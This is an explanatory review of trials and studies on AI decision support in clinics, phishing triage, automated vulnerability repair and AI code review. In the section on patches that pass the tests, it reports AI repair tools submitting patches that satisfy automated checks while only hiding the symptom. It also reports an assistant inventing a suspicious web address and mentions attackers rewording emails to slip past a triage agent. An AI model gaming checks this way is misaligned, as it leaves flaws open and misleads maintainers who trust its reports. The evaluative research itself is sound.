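More accurate predictions would give clinicians better reason to heed warnings. Hospitals were early to try machine learning on sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, so hospitals want to start antibiotics early. Epic, the medical records company, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

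Epic's sepsis model issued alerts for 6,971 of the hospital stays, or 18%, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who did. Clinicians were already treating most of the cases it caught, and only 183 alerts, or one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic overhauled the model in 2022.

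TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, appeared to do much better. In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five hospitals. The software monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were when the alert appeared, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

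Wong and colleagues measured only whether the predictions were correct. Adams and colleagues, who studied TREWS, compared patients by how staff responded to its alerts. All 6,877 patients in their analysis had an alert, so it includes no group treated without the software.

Prompt confirmation of alerts could be associated with lower mortality even if the software had no effect. A well-staffed ward would answer alerts sooner, start antibiotics sooner and lose fewer patients. Clinicians may also hesitate over patients with confusing symptoms, who may be harder to treat. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records. The evaluation also involved people who had developed TREWS. Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of success were more than four times as high when developers tested their own system.

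Comparing companies that act quickly on AI findings with companies that act slowly would have the same weakness. Researchers can avoid it by choosing at random who gets the tool.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, used AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship but is not a doctor. The tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Only a red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

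*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and chose the doctors who rated the notes, and several of the co-authors were from OpenAI.

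Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to good care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

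In the first month, clinicians had the tool and some training but little encouragement to use it. They left almost as many red warnings unresolved as the control group, for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, tracked how each clinician responded to red warnings, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors from 6.4% to 16%.

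Coaching may not explain all of that, because during the first month Penda also rewrote the tool's instructions and cut its average response time to under three seconds. By a rough calculation, the difference between 4.3% and 12.7% falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the benefit for ordering tests shrank slightly. The fall in unresolved warnings is better evidence that active rollout changed behaviour.

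Visits also took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the control group, mostly because clinicians spent more time on visits that triggered many responses from the tool. A busy clinic would have to make up the extra time.

### Two trials published in 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same tool at Penda's 16 clinics, this time with a patient outcome as the main measure. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Penda added no new incentives to use the tool.

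Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied AI feedback on care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from an AI model, and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient and later rated both versions without knowing which one the AI had influenced. Other doctors judged some of the plans from the written notes alone.

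| Study | What clinicians did | Reviewers who read the notes | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Followed 19.5% of red warnings fully and 57.3% partly | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.7 times as high with AI | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Changed prescriptions for 54% of patients | Preferred the plans revised with AI | Doctors who examined the patients saw little or no improvement |

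In the Kenyan trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the odds of failure were 23% lower after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The team estimated that detecting modest changes in hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

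Bad advice does not seem to explain the weak result in Kenya. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but thought clinicians' responses were unjustified in 72% of cases. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but where the advice is already mostly right, a better model can add little unless clinicians also act on it more often.

The Nigerian trial casts doubt on the measure. The AI's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. With AI comments, they ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

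Reviewers who see only the notes cannot tell when the health worker missed a symptom, and an AI that makes a plan more complete and consistent will impress them even if the plan doesn't suit the patient. Giving the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its comments but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

This weakens the Penda findings on errors and treatment plans, because both studies relied on experts reading notes. Korom and colleagues report that, by the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect better note-taking. The Nigerian trial is also limited, because it tested a prototype at two clinics and treated the examining doctor's judgement as correct.

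For an AI security report, the equivalent of the doctor who examined the patient is an engineer who tries to reproduce the flaw.

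## Controlled experiments with AI in security and software work

Researchers testing AI in security can use emails that experts have already classified, or plant flaws in a program themselves. This avoids much of the disagreement about whether an answer is right that often arises in tests of medical software. The researchers can then give the AI tool to some people and not others, or give several AI systems the same task, and count the correct answers.

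### Sorting reported phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails to the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. Most reported emails are harmless, but an analyst has to check each one. Microsoft sells an AI agent that makes the first judgement. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst was given 25 emails to classify, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported.

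Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group got their emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it had flagged as malicious came first. The remaining 59 got the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it. Everyone earned more for working quickly and accurately, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

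Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes they open only the emails the agent flags, which is how the product works. In the trial they opened every email, so Bono combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's answers on the rest. About 12 in 100 reported emails are malicious, so an analyst with a perfect agent would open 12 emails instead of 100. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping cleared emails and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

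The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails. On larger samples, though, Microsoft has found that about 80% of the emails the agent flags are malicious, and that the agent flags about 80% of malicious emails. Bono therefore changed some of the agent's verdicts to create false alarms and misses, and recalculated the gain.

| Share of reported emails that are malicious | Agent's accuracy | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with the control group |
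|---|---|---|
| 12% | Perfect | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | Perfect | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Bono's other main result, a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy, also assumes a perfect agent. With an 80% accurate agent, the improvement is 48%. Both figures are improvements in the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that are malicious with the share of malicious emails that get flagged. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. More than half of the emails that analysts in the control group called malicious were harmless. Analysts can't raise false alarms about emails that the agent has already closed.

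The agent did not clearly help analysts catch more attacks. Analysts with an 80% accurate agent caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% in the control group. After adjustment for experience, the gap was four points, which could easily be due to chance, but a rough calculation shows that the true loss could be as large as about 15 points. Based on the unadjusted figures, the agent would have to flag about 90% of malicious emails for analysts to match the control group.

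That comparison understates the agent's value because the control group had time to read everything. A team that could open only half of its reported emails would catch about 40% of the malicious ones unaided, far fewer than 70%. The agent therefore helps overloaded teams most.

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also spent 53% more time on each malicious email, though their total time hardly changed. When the agent flagged a harmless email, they made the same mistake about as often as the control group did (54% and 48%), so they were not simply agreeing with the agent. But they missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed only 17%. Bono concludes that companies may as well close cleared emails automatically, since analysts who reread them add little. Another possible conclusion is that people should check the agent's work without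 seeing its verdict.

Random assignment makes the comparison between groups valid, regardless of who funded the study. But Microsoft, which sells the agent, also chose the task, and only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious.

### AI in working security teams

Microsoft had studied live operations a year earlier, when its Security Copilot mainly summarized incidents and suggested next steps to a human analyst. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 security incidents from March to August 2024. In the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than the comparison group. They were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but both differences could be due to chance.

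The delay is what we would expect if teams need time to learn a tool, but this evidence is weaker than a trial. The organizations chose to adopt the tool, and Bono and colleagues point out that an organization might hire more analysts when it buys it. The result is barely statistically significant, and one change to the analysis reduced the estimate to about 23% and made it insignificant. Speed is also an incomplete measure, because an analyst who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm also resolves that incident quickly.

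*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines why analysts take up a tool or ignore it, which neither Microsoft study shows. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security team for about fourteen months and built an AI assistant for it. Given an alert, the assistant looked up the internet addresses and devices involved and drafted a report. It could read the team's systems but not change them. Experienced colleagues could choose to use it during the last four months.

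Analysts hardly used the assistant for the first four weeks. Its findings were accurate, but it reported them as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then made the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, as analysts did in their own reports. Use began to rise, and over the last four weeks analysts ran nearly half of all tickets through the assistant. Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions. A typical final report kept 98% of the assistant's draft when they used their own instructions, compared with 70% under the original ones.

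These comparisons are only suggestive, because analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant and had tried it on just three tickets before the screenshots arrived. But the researchers did see attitudes change when the screenshots appeared, and Penda's experience with coaching in Nairobi also suggests that accurate advice is not enough without further work.

Banstola and colleagues examined 108 tickets from six analysts in detail. The analysts used at least part of the assistant's draft in 91% of the tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They closed 26 of the 40 alerts the assistant called uncertain as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use this service, but the assistant could not find that in any database it could search. On another ticket,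 the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three regular users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They had no control group and compared recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. One of the three estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes without the assistant, but that analyst's median time with it was 20.6 minutes.

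### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest controlled test of AI that both finds and repairs flaws was a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, from 2023 to 2025. Competitors built systems that had to work without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Most of these were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not have memorized the answers. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

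A system could earn up to two points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program misbehave, and up to six for a patch. The organizers also scored how well it judged reports from other tools and matched its own proofs to its patches. Earlier answers earned more points, and a high error rate lowered the score.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. Many accounts of the final still give 77% and 61%, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws before correcting the number. These are combined totals, so a flaw counts as found if any system found it.

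DARPA also reported a cost of about $152 per task, which people often compare with the hundreds or thousands of dollars a company may pay an outside researcher for one flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task here means any successful proof, patch, report assessment or matched set, so one flaw could count several times for each team. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each distinct planted flaw they patched. The $8,300 figure is too high for a company running a single system, because seven teams were repeating each other's work, but $152 is far too low for the cost of repairing a flaw. Neither figure includes the two years the teams spent building the systems.

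### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven systems' code and the competition records and attributed most of the gap in scores to reliability. Some of the researchers had competed, including members of the winning Team Atlanta. Atlanta's system kept working throughout and scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. The second- and third-place systems stopped scoring partway through, probably after a program that needed about a terabyte of disk space overwhelmed them.

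To measure what the language models added, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing missed. Most of these were in tasks where the system had access to a recent code change and could analyze what it had broken.

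They then gave two simpler AI repair tools the planted flaws, each with an input that triggered it. One of the tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, meaning the program compiled, no longer crashed on the input, and still passed its own tests. Experts read these patches and judged 20 of the 53 wrong. Some hid the symptom, for instance by stopping a loop after a fixed number of rounds instead of correcting the mistake that made it endless. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but left another open.

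The best competition systems did better, but 16% to 21% of the patches submitted by the two highest-scoring teams were still wrong. This is a serious weakness for software makers, who rely on the same automatic checks when they accept a fix. If they record a flaw as repaired when it is not, it leaves their backlog but attackers can still use it.

Newer models have not removed the problem. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious real flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Both models had low success rates. Because the six flaws were chosen for their complexity, the results are weak evidence about routine repairs, and stronger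 models have appeared since. But the failures were of the same kinds as in the competition.

### What became of the competition systems

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but more than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The systems depended on a cloud set-up that the organizers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine a new program without the cloud set-up. Chin and colleagues built a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary computer and moved Atlanta's into it. Atlanta's system then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

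The real flaws that the systems found during the contest also needed human work. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how a security firm, Ada Logics, reproduced 27 of them before anyone told the maintainers. Some turned out not to matter. For example, Apache POI, a library that reads Office documents, warns users that a malformed file can cause any kind of error, so its maintainers don't treat such errors as security flaws. Other projects had already fixed the flaws.

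Later results are more encouraging. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in the final, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36, or 58% of the total. Team Atlanta reported 25 more in 16 projects. Of those vulnerabilities, maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed another eight. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now permanently hosts two of the tools.

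### Defending a service that has to stay up

In 2025 AI agents often seemed better at defence than attack. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 40 flaws that companies had paid outside researchers for reporting. OpenAI's Codex patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%. Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The other three agents were about equally good at both. Each patching task covered one known flaw, and no attacker tried to get around the patch.

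*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents defended their own machines while other agents tried to break in. The defending agents patched successfully in 54.3% of attempts, and the attacking agents gained a first foothold in 28.3%. But the defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping their services available, and to 15.2% when it required stopping every intrusion. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

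The availability condition is the realistic one. A hospital can always protect its payroll server by switching it off, but then nobody gets paid.

The contests do not show that the two sides are equal. The percentages are consistent with 46 attempts on each side, and with so few, the true gap under the availability condition could be anywhere from about 22 points in the attackers' favour to 14 in the defenders'. The agents came from a line of tools developed by the security company Alias Robotics. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the same company, cites the contests as evidence that AI defenders patch more often than attackers break in, but does not mention the availability condition.

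AI's attack skills have improved greatly since these contests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that although teams using AI solved hacking challenges faster, the best human team solved more of them. Neither result shows whether defending agents have improved as much.

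### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on AI and programming. It asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). People have since cited this figure as evidence that AI coding tools slow experts down.

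METR (2026) no longer treats its first experiment as a guide to current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and the new ones about 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable. More developers refused to take part, since it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse. It believes the real gain is larger than its estimates, but it has only weak evidence of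 how large.

Security researchers are likely to have the same difficulty. By the end of the university study, one analyst told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Once a team feels that way about a tool, researchers can no longer ask half its members to work without it. They could assign whole organizations to use a tool or not before they adopt it, but that requires many more participants and leaves out the organizations that adopt first.

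### Queues, owners, deployment and opponents

Each analyst in Bono's experiment had only 25 emails to handle. In a working team, analysts would spend the minutes saved on phishing on other alerts, so the benefit depends on what those alerts are. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 67% of security incidents go unresolved, so the saved time could help a great deal. But it could help very little if the next step, such as getting another department to disconnect a machine, is already what slows the team down.

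The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge accepted or rejected patches by their own rules. Nobody in the competition owned the software, so no maintainer had to understand a patch, defend it to users or support it for years. The university analysts were accountable for their decisions, which helps explain why they wanted to see the evidence before deciding.

The contest also did not include installing the patches, which repaired altered copies of programs that no hospital or company was running. Patches took an average of 45 minutes to submit, but that time covers only the repair step.

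The people who wrote the 11 malicious emails in the phishing trial also weren't trying to fool this particular agent. Attackers can buy the same product and reword an email until the agent clears it. At companies that close cleared emails automatically, no analyst would then read it. If rewording cut the share of malicious emails that the agent flags from 80% to 50%, the analysts in Bono's trial would catch about 44% of them instead of 70%. Unaided analysts make mistakes too, but different analysts make different ones, whereas an email that fools the agent at one company will probably fool it at every other company that uses it.

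## What software teams do with automated findings

Infer, a checking tool that Facebook uses, reads program code without running it and reports likely errors, such as a missing value that would crash an app. At first it ran overnight on all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of suspected errors. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of the errors to the programmers it thought best able to fix them. The fix rate, meaning the share of reported errors that someone fixes, was close to 0%.

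The team then moved the reports into code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Infer analyzed each change when the programmer submitted it and posted comments alongside those of the human reviewers, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. The fix rate rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and the share of false alarms, which the team put at under 20%, stayed the same.

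Facebook's programmers gave two reasons why errors are easier to deal with in a change under review than in old code. To fix old code, programmers have to drop their current task and recall how the code works, whereas someone whose change is under review is already thinking about that code. It is also hard to know who should fix an error in old code, since the person who wrote it may have left, but an error in a new change is usually the responsibility of the person submitting it.

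### What else changed with the timing

The two arrangements also reported different errors. The overnight list covered code that was already running, so a programmer could reasonably think that an error that had caused no trouble could wait. In code review, Infer normally reported only errors that the new change introduced, and a programmer who ignored one risked losing the reviewers' approval. The overnight figure rests on very few reports, but if the true rate had been 70%, chance alone could not have produced a figure near zero. The comparison can't show how much of the rise came from timing, ownership or the age of the code. Facebook could have separated these effects by delaying randomly chosen reports on new code by a day or two.

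The age of the code matters most for security. Code review catches flaws in new code, but AI searches of existing code produce something much closer to Infer's overnight list. Facebook's experience with Zoncolan, a second tool that looks for security and privacy flaws, suggests that such a list can work if it is somebody's job to deal with it. Zoncolan's reports on existing code go to security engineers, who pass the important ones to the programmers responsible. Engineers acted on more than 80% of its reports, and the tool detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs. The 80% is not a fix rate, because acting on an old flaw could mean only that a security engineer had opened a task.

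Google's engineers wrote in 2018 that they counted a report from their checking tools as a false alarm whenever programmers chose not to act on it, even if it was technically correct. They wanted such reports to make up no more than about 10% of a tool's comments in code review. Google also kept its widely used checks fairly simple. Facebook tolerated more false alarms for security flaws than for other errors, because a missed security flaw does more harm.

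Ignored reports are hard to count because programmers rarely give feedback on them. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, an AI tool that Google used to check code against its style and practice guides. Programmers gave explicit feedback on about 10% of its comments in code review and 2% of its warnings in the code editor, so Google estimated how many comments had led to a fix by looking at later changes to the code.

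### What programmers did with 54,713 AI comments

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and reviewers attach comments to particular lines. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI tools wrote on pull requests in 341 popular Python projects. Project members had marked 71% of the comments as resolved. Copilot wrote more than four-fifths of the comments, and 72.9% of its comments were marked as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

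To learn why the rest stayed open, the researchers read 470 discussions in which the author of a change had replied. In 114 of these, the programmer had accepted the advice but not marked the comment as resolved. Among the other 356, the most common reason for refusal was that the code was meant to work that way, which accounted for about a third of cases. In one project, an AI tool flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, and the developer replied that the delay was intended. In about a fifth, the tool was wrong, usually because it had reported a problem that did not exist. Others concerned problems that the programmer had already handled, in one case four lines above the comment.

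These reasons may not be typical, because only about 7% of the unresolved comments got a reply, and programmers may reply mainly when they disagree. The other 93% may have gone unanswered because they were wrong or trivial, or because nobody had time to read them.

By the researchers' measure, 75.5% of comments were useful when they included replacement code that the programmer could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of comments without it. The measure excludes comments that only an AI tool had resolved and adds those that programmers said they had dealt with. The gap was wider for errors in what the program does, which are the closest to security flaws (74.4% against 61.3%). Part of the gap is probably because simple problems are easier to write replacement code for. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the length, clarity and type of the comment, but those features together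 predicted a comment's outcome only slightly better than guessing. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which examined 4,486 AI comments in 51 projects, also found that comments containing code were more likely to lead to changes. Hospital warnings that let clinicians act immediately had a similar advantage.

### When a comment counts as resolved

Cynthia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues that seems to contradict theirs, since it found that 60% to 70% of AI review comments went unresolved. Much of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. Goldman and colleagues treated a comment as useful if it led to a code change. In the larger study by Cynthia and colleagues, a project member only had to press a button that closes the discussion, which people do for many reasons, including to clear away comments they have rejected. Neither figure shows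 how often AI reviewers are right. The samples also differ, since the larger study covers well-known open-source projects, mostly with one tool, while Goldman and colleagues compared an AI reviewer with human reviewers in a company setting.

Company reports add to the confusion, because each uses its own definition.

| Where | Comments counted | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
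| Facebook (Infer) | Automated reports on new changes | The programmer altered the change and the report disappeared | Over 70% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | AI comments in open-source Python projects | Someone closed the discussion | 71% |
| Goldman and colleagues | AI comments | The code changed | 30–40% |
| Beko, an appliance maker | AI comments | The comment was "resolved" | 73.8% |
| Google | All reviewers' comments | The programmer applied an edit that AI suggested | 7.5% |

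Google's 7.5% is the share of all review comments that programmers dealt with by accepting an AI-written edit. It is lower than the other figures but measures something different, and programmers may have dealt with most of the remaining comments by hand.

Even a change to the code may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer reformats the code, which makes the comment look out of date but fixes nothing. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version handles both correctly by moving the check into a separate function, but an edit to that function then lets zero through again. The review discussion could stay closed throughout these changes.

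To measure how often problems are wrongly treated as resolved, Alenezi constructed 441 problems in small programs and followed each through a series of edits. A rule that treated a problem as resolved once the commented lines had changed did so in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. A rule that stopped checking after the first successful test missed every problem that came back. Rerunning the tests whenever relevant code changed cut the first error rate to 11% and caught 80% of the problems that returned. These rates depend on how Alenezi built the examples and do not show how often real projects make the same mistakes. Rerunning the tests would still suit security, where an edit can reopen a flaw years after it was fixed.

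### A company ordered to double its output

AI tools that write code also give reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by how many of each engineer's pull requests were merged, or accepted into the shared code, per month.

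The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Hardly anything changed when the order came. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use, much as the returns to computers did over several years in the older studies of firms. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and attribute a rise of about 50% to each person's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

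The company's total pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
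| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. The number merged or rejected without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but the share they commented on fell from 39% to about 21%.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. These are reasonable tests for errors that break something, but weak tests for security flaws. A flaw that lets an attacker read private files does not stop the program from working, so nobody has a reason to undo the change until someone finds the flaw. That can take years, as it did in OpenBSD, and this study followed the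 company for less than a year after the order.

The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A software maker with a lot of old code, where long-standing flaws are, may gain much less.

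### Many more changes, a few more releases

A company short of reviewers can check less, as this one did, or let work wait. Demirer and colleagues, whose estimate of the elasticity of substitution was the starting point for the weak-link calculations, found signs of a backlog among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same date a year earlier, before most people had such tools. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users install.

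The gains shrink at each step towards the user. Autocomplete alone raised the number of lines written by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. The study's elasticity estimate of 0.25 is based on this shrinkage. In the four large app stores the study examined, total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so just as they were starting a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison for coding tools without AI and found very small effects. The figure for releases is the least certain because it covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. The data also cover only public projects and contain no direct measure of quality.

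The gap between commits and releases could also slow the installation of updates. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, the average release contains about twice as many changes. Software makers can publish an urgent fix on its own, but otherwise the hospital in the payroll example would have more to test before installing each update.

### Security changes written by AI

AI agents also open pull requests that are meant to improve security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 of these among 33,596 pull requests that five AI agents had opened in popular projects, mostly in the first nine months of 2025. Closed security requests took a median of 3.92 hours from opening to a decision, compared with 0.11 hours (less than seven minutes) for the agents' other requests. The means were much higher, at 97 and 38 hours, because a few requests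 waited for weeks.

Seven minutes is too short for a careful review. About two-thirds of requests came from Codex. Its ordinary requests closed in a median of about one minute, probably because the person who requested the change accepted it at once. The size of a change explains much of the remaining gap. Among requests with short or medium-length descriptions, projects accepted security changes as often as others and closed both within minutes. Among requests with long descriptions, which made up three-quarters of security requests, security changes took 16.5 hours to close and others took 5.7 hours.

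Security changes written by people in the same projects waited a median of seven hours, longer than those written by AI agents. But projects merged 61.5% of the agents' security changes, compared with 79.2% of people's. The agents' merge rate was lowest, at 54%, for changes that fixed a specific vulnerability.

For dependency updates, which replace an outside library with a newer version, the figure was 65.7%. The payroll company has to make this kind of change after the volunteers repair their library, so a refusal can leave a known flaw in place. The figure is based on about 100 decisions, so the true rate could be from about 56% to 75%. A project may also refuse an update because it has already chosen a newer version. Siddiq and colleagues note that projects also delayed or refused security updates from Dependabot, GitHub's older automatic update tool, which does not use a language model.

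In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) searched the same collection differently and found 675 requests. Projects had merged 52.4% and refused 32.4%, and the rest were still open. Excluding open requests, the merged share was 62%, close to Siddiq and colleagues' figure, but this is weak confirmation because both studies used the same data. Projects with many open requests were less likely to merge a new one, as we would expect if reviewers' time is scarce. Requests often failed for reasons other than a mistake in the code, such as missing tests or a lack of follow-up.

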